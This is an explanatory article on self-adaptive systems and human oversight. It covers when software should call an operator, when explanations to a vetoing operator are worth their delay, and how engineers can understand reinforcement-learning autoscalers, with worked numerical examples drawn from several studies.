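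These results come from at most four pilots, flying at one speed and height. Safety limits on the research controller prevented landing tests, so the researchers used the formation task as a substitute. Schaefer and colleagues estimate an overall improvement of roughly 50 per cent, based on pilots' ratings for holding the target with the two faults in their study, but they had no measure of how much complexity each version added.

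## When should software call an operator? A model from renewable-energy monitoring

The F/A-18 pilots decided when to turn adaptation on. For software that mostly runs unattended, designers must instead decide when the software should call a person. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, worked out an answer for the Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS), which collects readings from equipment such as wind towers and solar panels. When new equipment overloads DCAS, the software can add capacity by itself or call an operator, who does the job better but takes longer and may fail.

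### Two ways to add capacity

DCAS, made by the company Critical Software, runs on computers called processor nodes, which fetch readings from the devices and pass them to a database. Each node runs several small programs called pollers. A poller requests data from a device and waits until the device replies or a time limit passes. This waiting is the system's main bottleneck and lets a few slow devices hold up many others.

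Two of the system's adaptations need no operator. DCAS can poll unresponsive devices less often and change how many pollers run on a node. If the nodes are full when more devices join the network, it has to start another node, which engineers call scaling out.

The automatic way of scaling out is fast but limited. It starts a node that staff have prepared in advance and attaches only the new devices to it, leaving every other device where it was. An operator can also move the existing devices around. To do this, the operator works out which devices need a node, decides which of them can go on nodes that are already running, restarts the nodes whose devices have changed, and deploys the new one. Cámara and colleagues gave the two methods these values:

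| | Automatic method | Operator's method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra requests handled per second | 80 | 150 |
| Extra running cost | $1 an hour | $1 an hour |
| Time allowed before the software checks the result | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| If the new devices still have no node | The attempt ends with an error | The software tries the automatic method |

The system adapts the number of nodes and the assignment of devices to them. The operator deploys one node at a time and has 50 seconds for each. The instruction arrives as a text message that identifies the node by number. It does not include which devices are waiting or why the software did not use the automatic method, though reading a fuller explanation would take up some of the 50 seconds. That limit already looks short, since Cámara and colleagues describe the manual process as slow and demanding.

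### Opportunity, willingness and capability

Whether to call the operator depends on how likely the operator is to succeed. Cámara and colleagues estimate this using three factors from a model that Eskins and Sanders devised for analysing computer security.

Opportunity covers whether the operator can do the task at all. For DCAS, the software can call the operator only if they are on site and not busy.

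Willingness covers passing influences on whether the operator will carry the task through, such as workload, fatigue and stress. The DCAS model uses only stress, on a scale from 0 to 10:

willingness = (10 − stress) ÷ 10

Capability covers lasting attributes, here the operator's level of training on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Above 0.8, capability is 1.
- From 0.4 to 0.8, capability equals the training level.
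- Below 0.4, capability is the training level divided by 3.

For an operator who is on site and free, the chance of success is capability × willingness. Three operators show how the factors combine:

| Training | Stress | Capability | Willingness | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The third operator is perfectly calm but has too little training for calmness to help much. The formula's result also jumps at its two boundaries. A calm operator with training of 0.39 has a 13 per cent chance of success, and one with 0.40 has a 40 per cent chance. A small error in measuring someone's training could therefore reverse the decision to call them.

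### What a call is worth

A chance of success does not settle the matter, because a failed call also costs time. Cámara and colleagues compare the options by utility, which combines the system's two aims of handling requests quickly and running few nodes:

utility = 0.8 × (requests per second ÷ maximum requests per second) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes ÷ available nodes)

The weights make performance four times as important as cost. The model sums utility over every step of a run lasting 200 units of time, so a method that brings a large improvement late can score lower than one that brings a small improvement early.

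Suppose that DCAS is handling 400 requests a second out of a possible 800, with two of its five nodes running. These capacities are illustrative, while the gains and delays come from the table of methods above. Utility starts at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The automatic method raises it to 0.56 and a successful operator raises it to 0.63. If each unit of time is one second and both methods take all the time allowed, the totals are:

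- Automatic method: 10 seconds at 0.52 and 190 at 0.56, which makes 111.6.
- Operator succeeds: 50 seconds at 0.52 and 150 at 0.63, which makes 120.5.
- Operator fails: 60 seconds at 0.52, while the software waits for the operator and then for the automatic method, and 140 at 0.56, which makes 109.6.

Calling the operator therefore risks 2 points for a possible gain of 8.9. It raises the expected total if the chance of success is above 2 ÷ 10.9, or about 18 per cent. Calling the well-trained operator gives an expected total of 118.3 and calling the second gives 112.9, both better than the automatic method. Calling the third gives only 110.7, so the software should not call that operator. The threshold is low because the automatic method is still available after a failure. Without that fallback, a failed call would leave DCAS overloaded for the whole run.

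The threshold also depends on the owner's priorities. If the weights were 0.7 for performance and 0.3 for cost, the benefit of the automatic method would barely exceed the cost of a node, so DCAS would lose little by waiting for the operator. The threshold would fall to about 5 per cent, and even the third operator would be worth calling. A follow-up chapter, *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* (Camara, Garlan and colleagues, 2016), reports experiments showing that business preferences and the kind of human involvement can both change the outcome.

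### A game against the environment

The arithmetic above covers one decision with two possible results. A real installation may require many decisions in a row, with random and outside events between them. Cámara and colleagues therefore describe DCAS as a stochastic game, in which players take turns and some moves have random results.

One player is the system, which includes the software and the operator. The other is the environment, meaning everything the system does not control. On its turn, the system can start a method of adding capacity or wait for one to finish. When the operator's time is up, the outcome depends on chance. For the second operator above, there is a 30 per cent chance that the new node is added successfully and a 70 per cent chance that the system turns to the automatic method. After each round, the system earns a score equal to its current utility. The model treats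 the environment as an opponent that tries to keep the score low.

A program called PRISM-games works through the possible sequences of moves and chance results to calculate the highest average score that the system can guarantee, however the environment plays. The researchers ran it twice for each combination of training and stress, which they call a state, once with the automatic strategy and once with the strategy that calls the operator first. Comparing the two scores in every state shows when to call the operator.

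Treating the environment as an opponent is useful for planning against the worst case, in which it could slow the network just as the operator starts work. In the DCAS example, though, the environment can only advance the clock, so the published results reflect ordinary chance and don't show how the strategies would perform under difficult conditions. The game also puts the operator and the software on the same side. Cámara and colleagues planned to make people separate players in later work, because operators may have motives that conflict with the organisation's policy.

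### How much better it is to choose

On the map, the operator strategy is better in about 45 per cent of states. It is never better if training is below 0.4, however calm the operator is, or if stress is above 8. A fully trained operator at stress 8 has a 20 per cent chance of success, and a calm operator just below the training limit has a 13 per cent chance. The break-even chance in the published model must therefore be roughly between 13 and 20 per cent, close to the 18 per cent in the example above.

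| Policy | Average utility | What choosing by state adds |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the automatic method | 112.75 | 5.42 (4.8%) |
| Always call the operator first | 114.66 | 3.51 (3.1%) |
| Use the better strategy in each state | 118.17 | – |

Cámara and colleagues report a larger improvement of 8.93 points, which they express as 7.94 per cent over the automatic method and 7.81 per cent over the operator strategy. They define the improvement in a footnote as the difference between the better and the worse strategy in each state, so 8.93 is the sum of the two gains in the table (5.42 + 3.51). It measures the advantage over a designer who picks the worse strategy in every state. A company that already uses one strategy throughout would gain 3 to 5 per cent.

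Results vary more from state to state than these averages show. The whole gain over the automatic method comes from the 45 per cent of states where the operator strategy does better, so the average gain in those states is about 12 points, or nearly 11 per cent. In the other states, calling the operator first lowers the score by about 6.4 points on average, to about 106. The automatic method takes over after a failure, so Cámara and colleagues' statement that the strategy yields no utility under high stress cannot be literally true.

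The averages also give every combination of training and stress the same weight, but a real control centre would not have as many untrained operators as expert ones. If its staff were all well trained and usually calm, calling them would nearly always be right, and checking their stress first would add little. The method is most useful when operators vary widely or when one operator's condition changes a lot during a shift.

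### What the model leaves out

No operators took part in the study. The researchers chose the formulas for willingness and capability, and used example values for the benefits and delays of each method. They say that in practice these numbers would come from experts or from data on similar systems, and they left experiments with people for later. The results show that a rule for calling operators can be calculated, and what it would recommend if the assumptions were correct, but the study did not test whether operators under stress 5 finish half as many tasks as operators under no stress.

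Some of the assumptions probably make calling look better than it is. The utility formula doesn't count the operator's time, so any small expected gain justifies an interruption. Stress stays the same however often the software calls. The practitioners whom Weyns and colleagues surveyed worried about people becoming a bottleneck, and a model with one operator and one request cannot represent this. The 50-second deadline is also too simple. In the model, the operator has either finished or failed when it passes, but a real operator could be halfway through restarting a node when the software starts the automatic method, so both would be changing the same system at once.

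The model also treats training as fixed, although Bainbridge's argument about manual skill suggests that it would fall if the operator rarely practised. An operator with a training level of 0.45 gets calls only when fairly calm. If lack of practice lowered that level below 0.4, the calls would stop and the operator would have even less chance to recover the skill. A designer could prevent this by counting practice as a benefit and having the software make some calls that bring no net benefit in the short run.

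The operator also has no part in deciding whether the adaptation is a good idea. Cámara and colleagues name three ways in which people can help a self-adaptive system: supplying information that sensors miss, contributing to decisions, and carrying out changes. Their model covers only the last. Suppose a configuration error makes DCAS register the same hundred devices twice. An operator might spot this at once, but the message is only a request to start a new node. If the operator ignores it, the software starts the node after 50 seconds.

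By Baum and Laux's definition, the paper's phrase "human-in-the-loop" is misleading because the system does not wait for the operator to act. The operator is not "on the loop" either, because the strategy does not let them cancel the automatic method. They perform a task for the system, and someone else would have to oversee it.

The operator's advantage may also be temporary. It exists because the operator could move existing devices between nodes and the automatic method could not. If engineers added that ability to the software, most of the reason for calling an operator would disappear, though there would still be a case for asking a person to judge whether the new devices are genuine.

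### Warning the operator in advance

An operator who receives an unexpected message has to drop another task and work out what is going on before starting the new one. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to messages that tell operators about a task before they have to do it. An early notice can help people turn their attention to the task and understand its context. The framework draws on cognitive science research into attention and represents the benefit as better understanding of the task.

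In DCAS, the software might send a message at 11:50 saying that a wind farm will connect 60 devices at noon and may need another node. The operator could finish a phone call and look up which nodes have room. If this raised the second operator's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected utility of calling in the worked example would rise from 112.9 to 115.1. If the operator overlooked half of these notices, the average benefit would halve.

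Sending a notice is not always worthwhile, because it interrupts the operator's work and the wind farm may connect late or not at all. Operators who receive many unnecessary notices may also start to ignore them, including the ones that matter. The method in *Hey!* calculates when to send a notice, and in what form, based on the chance that the operator will ignore it, the operator's training, and the state of the system and its surroundings. The researchers demonstrated the method on a scenario in which people and robots deliver goods together.

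Message length also matters when time is short. *Timing the Message* (2025) treats each notification as a choice of topic, total length, and the word at which the reader has understood enough. The software infers from a person's behaviour what they do not know, then picks a message they can understand before something fails. Such messages start with an instruction and add context only if there is time. For DCAS, this could mean sending "Deploy node 7" when only seconds remain, and adding the names of the waiting devices when there are several minutes. The short version is quicker to act on but gives the operator less chance to notice if the instruction is wrong.

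### Later tests with people

In the master's thesis *Determining the Effectiveness of Human Interaction in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Lloyd (2016) directly measured the three human factors: opportunity, willingness and capability. Lloyd built a stock-market prediction program that worked alone when it could and brought in a person when expert help seemed useful. The program monitored the three factors as mental states using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. All three helped predict whether the program would do better alone or with the person, and willingness was the best predictor.

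This only partly supports checking the operator's condition before calling. Forecasting share prices takes judgement, but a DCAS operator follows a procedure, for which training may matter more. Few operators would want their employer to record their brain activity throughout a shift, so a practical system would need another way to estimate willingness.

One alternative is to learn from how people have performed. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, did this for robots that assist patients and sometimes get stuck. Their method estimates each operator's ability and updates the estimate after every attempt to help a robot. It combines these estimates with the urgency of the task and each operator's workload, then sends each new failure to the operator with the best expected result. In simulations and user studies, robots spent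 less time idle and work was spread more widely among operators than when failures were assigned at random. Random assignment is a weak baseline, since a human dispatcher would at least avoid people who were already busy. But the method does correct the DCAS model's fixed training level and lack of a queue.

Workload can matter more than ability when requests arrive together. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) tested people on sorting objects into hostile and harmless ones. Their accuracy roughly fitted a model in which each case takes 12 seconds, so a person can properly handle only ten in a two-minute round.

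*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) comes closest to testing when software should call an operator. Participants supervised a robot exploring an area while also classifying objects on a screen. The study compared a policy that learned when to send alerts with a fixed threshold and with no alerts. The robot explored significantly more area with the learned policy than with either alternative, and participants received fewer alerts than with the threshold. The learned policy relied on predictions of how well the robot would do alone and how much the person would help. On average, it predicted the person's helpfulness as 0.63, close to the actual 0.65.

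Participants said it was hard to divide their attention between the two tasks, and that alerts saved them from constantly checking the robot. They mostly decided to step in when they saw it stop, slow down or return to places it had already explored. A DCAS operator working elsewhere on the site would see no such sign of an overloaded node, and so would depend much more on the alert.

Software can also run the calculation continuously and give the result to the operator, who makes the decision. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), tested this with 180 people who supervised simulated drones delivering 40 parcels. The drones chose their own tasks. Participants could add or remove drones, and had to finish in time with as few as possible because each one cost money. This resembles the DCAS problem of adding nodes, except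 that a person decided how much capacity to add.

The researchers used PRISM, from the same family of tools as PRISM-games, to repeatedly simulate the rest of the mission from the drones' current positions and battery levels. Participants saw the time by which the mission had a 99 per cent chance of being complete, and how that time would change with one drone more or fewer. The researchers did not show them the probability of success, which they thought might be hard to interpret. The forecasts improved the combined performance of people and drones without significantly increasing participants' workload.

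A display that looks scientific might improve performance simply by making people more confident. To check this, Abioye and colleagues added a dummy forecast that picked a random completion time between 200 and 400 seconds away, even if only one parcel was left. They divided the participants into three groups of 60, one for each pairing of the real forecast, the dummy and no forecast. They also removed the drones' random breakdowns to spare participants the stress of losing one unexpectedly, so the results do not cover operators under the kind of stress that the DCAS model treats as decisive.

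## When is an explanation worth the delay? An operator who can veto a control system

The DCAS operator could carry out changes but could not block them. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) studied the opposite arrangement, where the system changes itself and an operator on the loop can override a change that looks doubtful. The operator may know something the system does not, but needs to understand a decision to judge it. Because reading an explanation takes time, the paper proposed that the system should calculate whether one is worth giving. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) then evaluated the method on a realistic industrial control system.

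### Overriding a change in an industrial plant

Industrial control systems run physical equipment in places such as power stations and water treatment plants. An attacker can cause physical harm by manipulating the values of sensors or of actuators, which are the pumps, valves and other parts that carry out commands (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024, *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*). An adaptive control system can respond to a suspected attack by changing how it runs the plant, but this does harm if there was no attack.

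Suppose a water tank has a level sensor and flow meters on its inlet and outlet pipes. The sensor shows a steady level, while the meters show more water entering than leaving. The system concludes that someone has tampered with the sensor and decides to estimate the level from the meters instead. If an engineer is recalibrating one of the meters that morning, the system is about to discard its only correct reading of the level. The operator may have seen the engineer arrive, which would be a reason to veto the decision.

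In the framework of Adepu and colleagues, the system adapts how it controls the plant, and the operator can override its adaptation decisions. The system also decides whether to show the operator an explanation, and which one, counting the delay to action against explaining.

### Content, effect and cost

Adepu and colleagues describe an explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its cost.

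An explanation can range from one line to a full comparison of options. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) lists what a full explanation of a plan could cover: the goal, the chosen plan, its expected results, the reasonable alternatives, why the system rejected them, and what would change if the priorities changed. Garlan's group built a program that produces part of such an explanation for a robot crossing a building. After choosing a route, the program plans again, requiring one result, such as travel time, to improve. It then shows the user what the alternative would make worse. In one example, the robot's route takes five minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and the alternative takes four minutes with 0.4. The program avoids alternatives that score almost the same as the chosen plan, since they show little about the trade-off.

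For the water tank, such an explanation might be that the system considered closing the inlet valve instead, but rejected this because it would cut the town's supply by a fifth. An operator who knows that the town has plenty of stored water could then object to the reason as well as the decision.

Explanations are meant to improve operators' judgement. In 2020, Li and colleagues described this as helping operators calibrate their confidence in the system. The 2022 version adds that explanations can increase operators' knowledge of the system, which may make them better at intervening.

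An explanation delays the response and creates a risk that the operator will make a bad judgement. For example, an operator who learns that the system relied on two old flow meters might veto a correct response to a real attack.

### The condition under which explaining pays

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 20 of every 100 adaptations at the plant are wrong. Allowing a wrong adaptation carries a penalty of 100 points, because the tank may overflow. Vetoing a right one carries a penalty of 30, because a backup switch limits the damage.

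| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong adaptations that the operator blocks | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Right adaptations that the operator blocks | 4 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Loss from wrong adaptations | 16 × 100 = 1,600 | 6 × 100 = 600 |
| Loss from wrong vetoes | 4 × 30 = 120 | 8 × 30 = 240 |
| Average loss per adaptation, before delay | 17.2 | 8.4 |

With no operator, the average loss would be 20 points. The power to veto therefore reduces the loss by only 2.8 points on its own, and the explanation reduces it by another 8.8. If the operator needs two minutes to read the explanation and each minute of delay adds 2 points to the loss, the delay adds 4 points and the explanation still gives a net reduction of 4.8.

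In general, explaining pays when:

p × (b₁ − b₀) × W − (1 − p) × (v₁ − v₀) × V > D

Here p is the chance that the adaptation is wrong. The operator blocks a wrong adaptation with probability b₀ without an explanation and b₁ with one, and blocks a right adaptation with probability v₀ or v₁. W is the loss from a wrong adaptation, V is the loss from a wrong veto, and D is the average loss from the delay. In the example, the explanation reduces the expected loss from wrong adaptations and wrong vetoes by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.05 × 30 = 8.8, which is more than the loss of 4 from the delay.

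The same calculation can choose how much to explain. Suppose a one-line message takes half a minute to read and leads the operator to block 10 of the 20 wrong adaptations, along with the same 8 right ones. It saves 4.8 points before delay. The best choice then depends on how quickly the situation is getting worse:

| Cost of each minute of delay | Net gain from the short message | Net gain from the full explanation | Best choice |
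|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3.8 | 4.8 | Full explanation |
| 6 points | 1.8 | −3.2 | Short message |
| 12 points | −1.2 | −15.2 | Silence |

Giving no explanation can be better even if reading one takes no time. Suppose only 20 adaptations in 1,000 are wrong. The full explanation leads the operator to block 10 more of these, which saves 1,000 points, but also 49 more of the 980 right ones, which loses 1,470. An operator who vetoes too readily does more harm when the system is more reliable, because there are more right adaptations to block. With these numbers, an explanation that takes no time to read helps only if more than about 3 per cent of adaptations are wrong.

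Hand arithmetic is enough for a single decision with fixed penalties, but in a real plant the tank keeps filling while the operator reads, and one adaptation affects the next. Li and colleagues therefore used PRISM, which also produced the drone forecasts in the previous section, to find the choices, including whether to give an explanation, with the best expected utility over a sequence of events.

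*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021), a paper on smart homes and similar spaces, offers a simpler rule, in which the need for an explanation rises with the cost and complexity of an action and falls with how often users have seen it. Advice to cool a greenhouse full of seedlings, for example, needs more explanation than advice to watch a film. The rule partly agrees with the formula, since a higher cost raises W and an unfamiliar action probably leaves the operator with a low b₀. But it leaves out urgency. An emergency shutdown is costly, complex and rare, so under this rule it needs a long explanation just when the operator has the least time to read one.

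### When the operator carries out the change

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) describes a related model in which the operator carries out adaptations instead of judging them. These adaptations involve physical changes that software cannot make. The example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests.

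An operator who does not understand the system's goal may do the task badly. An explanation therefore affects the operator's ability to carry out the change, whereas in the DCAS model that ability depended only on training and stress. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) describes explanation as one tactic within a larger strategy, which the system selects using information about the operator's capability and the resources needed to generate the explanation. Li and colleagues calculated the strategy with PRISM-games.

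The condition is simpler when the operator helps with the adaptation but doesn't decide whether it should happen. Suppose an explanation raises the operator's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, and success is worth 50 points. The explanation then adds 10 points on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer than 10. There are no wrong vetoes to count in this case, so a designer who used this model for an operator with a veto would miss the 49 extra ones and explain too often. A designer could also make the reverse mistake and explain too rarely to an operator who helps with the adaptation. Someone who has to replace a network cable under pressure may need to know which cable and why, even if the system's decision to replace it is almost certainly right.

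### Predicting how an explanation changes a person's judgement

Both models require the designer to know in advance how an explanation will affect the operator. Garlan reports an experiment that measured such an effect, using the robot described above. The researchers gave each participant a set of priorities among travel time, safety and intrusiveness, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best option for those priorities. It was not the best option in 24 of the 48 scenarios. All 99 participants saw the plan and its expected results, and 49 of them also saw an alternative and the robot's reason for rejecting it.

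In a logistic regression, the odds of being correct were 3.8 times as high for participants with explanations as for those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). If people without explanations were right half the time, for example, an explanation would raise this to about 79 per cent. Participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot, which supports the low rate of unaided vetoes in the water-tank example.

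The result is good evidence that explanations can help people judge a plan, but it is too imprecise to settle when a control system should give one. Suppose the measured effect applied at the water plant, where the operator without an explanation blocks 20 per cent of wrong adaptations and 5 per cent of right ones. Before counting the delay, explaining would save 3.3 points at the low end of the confidence interval and 9.8 at the high end. The delay loses 4 points, so explaining would be worthwhile at the high end but not at the low end.

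The experiment is also relevant to whether explanations cause wrong vetoes. The analysis assumed that an explanation improves the odds of a correct answer equally for good and bad plans. If that is true of plant operators, explanations would reduce wrong vetoes, and an explanation that caused no delay would always be worth giving. If explanations mostly make people more suspicious, they would increase wrong vetoes, as in the example. A designer would need to measure the rates of correct answers for good and bad plans separately, with operators under time pressure.

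An explanation can also be wrong. The robot's explanations came from the same model it used to plan, and nobody was feeding it false data. At a plant under attack, the explanation may be based on readings that the attacker controls. Fung and colleagues found weaknesses in methods for identifying which sensor or actuator caused an alarm, and suggested using the methods for work that does not have to happen in real time. An operator who trusts a mistaken explanation of which sensor is at fault could do worse than one who receives no explanation.

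Even a correct estimate of the effect goes out of date. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) argues that a system's model for producing explanations should fit the individual, because people differ in their knowledge, preferences and attention. As they gain experience, they may want to hide explanations they no longer need. The model also has to change whenever the system adapts or learns. The paper identifies ways to detect that an update is due but leaves the updating to future work. In the water plant, b₁ and v₁ would need new measurements after a major adaptation, when operators have had the least practice with the new behaviour.

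### Who decides when the system has to explain itself

A system that chooses when to explain its decisions also has some control over when people question them. This is a serious problem for the veto, because the system decides whether to explain using its own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. If it estimates 2 per cent when the true chance is 20 per cent, it does not explain, and the plant loses the 4.8 points per adaptation that explaining would have saved. Adepu and colleagues want an operator partly to detect problems that the system has missed, but those problems cannot raise the system's estimate. The system is therefore likely to give no explanation in some of the cases where the operator's knowledge would be most useful.

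*You just can't go around killing people* (Menkes, 2025) considers a person who can take over from an automated agent, and proposes using explanations to help optimise the number of interventions. Too many takeovers show that the person has no confidence in the agent and make the agent much less useful. But the number of interventions is a poor measure of success by itself, because a persuasive explanation could reduce it by preventing correct vetoes.

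One reply is that the system should control only the explanations it volunteers, and operators should be able to ask for one at any time. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) supports a similar division. It derives requirements from scenarios with a traffic management system, including one where a man asks for an explanation because he wants to cross an intersection safely. Under these requirements, the system should adapt the timing and presentation of explanations to the person, but an explanation that someone explicitly requests must be correct. Garlan's group was also working on a program that lets users ask why the robot did not take a different route. The program replans with the user's suggestion as a constraint and explains the consequences, and the user can then ask a narrower question.

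This helps an operator who already suspects something. It helps less when the operator has no reason to ask, and Garlan's participants tended to agree with the robot when it gave no reasons. The plant's owner could also require the system to explain some adaptations at random, regardless of its calculation. If it explained one in 20 of the adaptations it would otherwise leave unexplained, the system in the example would lose about 0.2 points per adaptation when its 2 per cent estimate is right. Over 1,000 such adaptations, operators would veto about 6 of the 50 explained if the estimate is right, and about 11 if one adaptation in five is wrong. The number of vetoes would therefore give the owner some independent evidence about the estimate.

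Random explanations would also teach operators how the system behaves. The formula includes only the benefit to the current decision, although Adepu and colleagues expect explanations to add to operators' knowledge. An explanation that loses one point on the current decision is still worth giving if it improves each of the next 50 decisions by a tenth of a point.

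## Can engineers understand a system that learns how to adapt?

Garlan's robot could explain its route because people had written the model it planned with. A system that learns to adapt by trial and error instead stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Its engineers still have to find out whether it learned what they intended. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) tested whether a dashboard could help engineers do this for a simulated web service.

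### A web service that learns from rewards

The service resembles the news site with its autoscaler. It can start and stop servers, and it can change the share of requests that get optional extras such as recommendations, which earn money but take a lot of computing. Nobody writes a rule for when to do either. The service uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to choose the actions that bring the most reward in total. Metzger and colleagues combined three goals in the reward:

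reward = 4 × user satisfaction + 2 × revenue + 1 × running costs

Satisfaction falls as pages get slower. Running costs count against the reward, so extra servers lower it. Every change to the system also carries a penalty of 0.1, which discourages constant switching.

The program learns from experience to estimate the total reward to come if it takes action A in situation S. This estimate is written Q(S, A). A neural network stores the estimates because traffic and response times vary continuously, so no table could list every case.

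The program usually takes the action with the highest value, but while it is learning it also picks some actions at random, in case they turn out better. If it did this in 5 per cent of rounds, with a round every 15 seconds, an operator would see about 12 random choices an hour. An explanation of such a choice in terms of goals would be false, because the program was experimenting.

Even without random choices, the behaviour can look wrong. In one scenario, the service had finished its initial learning after more than 22,000 steps and was running ten servers, with extras on a tenth of requests. Around the time traffic rose, it shut down two servers and stopped the extras. An engineer who saw it remove servers during a surge might well report a fault. But pages without extras take much less computing, so eight servers were enough to keep users satisfied. The service had given up revenue to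 save money and keep its pages fast.

### Tracing a change to a goal, or replaying what led to it

Researchers had ways to explain adaptations before learning systems became common. Metzger and colleagues summarise one from 2012, in which Bencomo and colleagues kept a model of the system's goals available while it ran and explained its behaviour with records expressed in terms of those goals. For the web service, such a record might show that the goal "keep pages fast" was at risk, that the service dropped the extras to protect it, and that the goal "earn revenue" suffered as a result. This is easy to follow because it uses the owner's terms, but developers have to assume in advance how the environment behaves, and those assumptions may be wrong.

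Engineers can also study the system's history. García-Domínguez and colleagues proposed a model that records the system's state over time and lets people search it, either after an event or while the system runs. An engineer could ask for every time the number of servers fell while traffic rose, and compare the response times before and after. However, the engineer has to know what to ask. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues later found a way to select interesting moments automatically, and applied the method to decisions that a system had learned.

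A replay can show that the service removed two servers just before it dropped the extras, but not what gain it had predicted. To see the prediction, an engineer needs some access to the values the program has learned.

### Splitting the reward into parts

XRL-DINE, the technique behind the dashboard that Metzger and colleagues tested, trains a separate learner for each goal. Each learner assigns every action a value for its goal, and the service takes the action whose values have the highest sum. The numbers below are illustrative but follow the pattern of one decision in the simulation, in which the service changed nothing.

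| | No change | Add a server | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 8.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Revenue | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Running costs | −3.0 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

The dashboard can also subtract the lowest value in each row from every value in that row. Satisfaction then contributes 3.0, 2.6 and 0, and the three sums become 5.0, 4.1 and 2.0. The ranking stays the same, but the chart shows only the differences between the actions.

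Satisfaction contributes most to the winning action, but running costs decide the choice between making no change and adding a server. Satisfaction favours no change by only 0.4, while revenue favours a new server by 1.0. Running costs favour no change by 1.5, which is enough to outweigh revenue. Metzger and colleagues also found that the relatively small influence of running costs decided the choice in the simulation.

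When goals conflict over a decision, XRL-DINE also produces a sentence naming the action that one goal favours and the goal that dominated the actual choice. Here the sentence would be that adding a server would serve revenue, but that making no change is currently more important for user satisfaction. An engineer who wanted more servers might then lower the weight of user satisfaction. In this example, even a weight of zero would not produce the extra server, whereas cutting the weight of running costs by two-thirds would. The engineer could work this out from the chart, but not from the sentence.

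The dashboard flags steps where a single goal strongly favours a different action, and steps where the expected reward reaches a peak or a trough, so engineers don't have to inspect every step. They can adjust how many flags appear.

The service adapts its servers and extras and, as it learns, how it chooses between actions. An engineer can change the reward in one step, for example by giving revenue more weight. The engineer can see recent conditions, actions and rewards, along with the values behind each choice. The engineer has no deadline, because the dashboard is for finding errors in the reward, not for vetoing single actions. A correction may be slow to take effect, because the service has to learn again. At 15 seconds a step, 22,000 steps would take almost four days, although a simulator can run them faster.

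### What 54 people could work out from the dashboard

In early 2023, 54 people completed an online questionnaire about 21 consecutive steps of the service's operation. Most were students or researchers, and about six worked in industry. They knew the service's three goals and possible actions, but not the weights in the reward. In eight multiple-choice tasks, they had to identify why the service was in a certain state, why it had chosen one action over another and how certain it was, and which goals its choices served.

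Participants got 76 per cent of the answers right, compared with 21 per cent for random guessing. A third of the participants solved all eight tasks. They scored lowest, at 61 and 63 per cent, on two tasks about why the service had made one decision instead of another, which is what a person with a veto would most need to know.

A task took 77 seconds on average. Metzger and colleagues report two-thirds of a minute per correct task, but their result was 0.67 correct tasks per minute, or about a minute and a half for each. An autoscaler that runs every 15 seconds would complete six rounds in that time. This is fast enough for an engineer reviewing yesterday's behaviour, but too slow for approving changes as they happen.

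Only 22 participants correctly answered all the control questions, which checked their understanding of the introduction. They averaged 82 per cent on the tasks. The other 32 therefore averaged about 72 per cent, so even people who had not understood part of the introduction could use much of the dashboard.

Comparing the results with guessing may make the dashboard look more useful than a fairer comparison would. Metzger and colleagues did not use a control group because they thought people without the dashboard would have no realistic chance of solving the tasks. That is plausible for questions about the learned values, but a plain list of traffic levels and actions might have been enough for some of the others. In a 2024 journal article with the same title, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues divided 73 software engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it, and asked how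 confident participants were in their answers. Comparing the two groups can separate what the dashboard contributes from what people would work out anyway.

The tasks in the 2023 study were also about decisions the service had already made. Someone who can read from a labelled chart that revenue favoured another server may still be unable to predict what the service will do in the next surge.

### What would have made it act otherwise?

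A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have made a different choice. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, generated such explanations for a simulated bike-sharing scheme modelled on New York's. A learned program moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. It loses reward for every bike a station is short, and a very small amount for every bike it moves. If it sends eight bikes from station 2 to station 4, a counterfactual might be that it would have sent them to station 3 if that station had held two bikes instead of nine. A supervisor can compare this with local knowledge. If station 3 is next to a stadium where a match is about to end, the supervisor knows that the program hasn't accounted for the crowd.

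A suitable alternative is hard to find among all the possible ones because 38 numbers describe each situation. The researchers compared four methods, which take two broad approaches.

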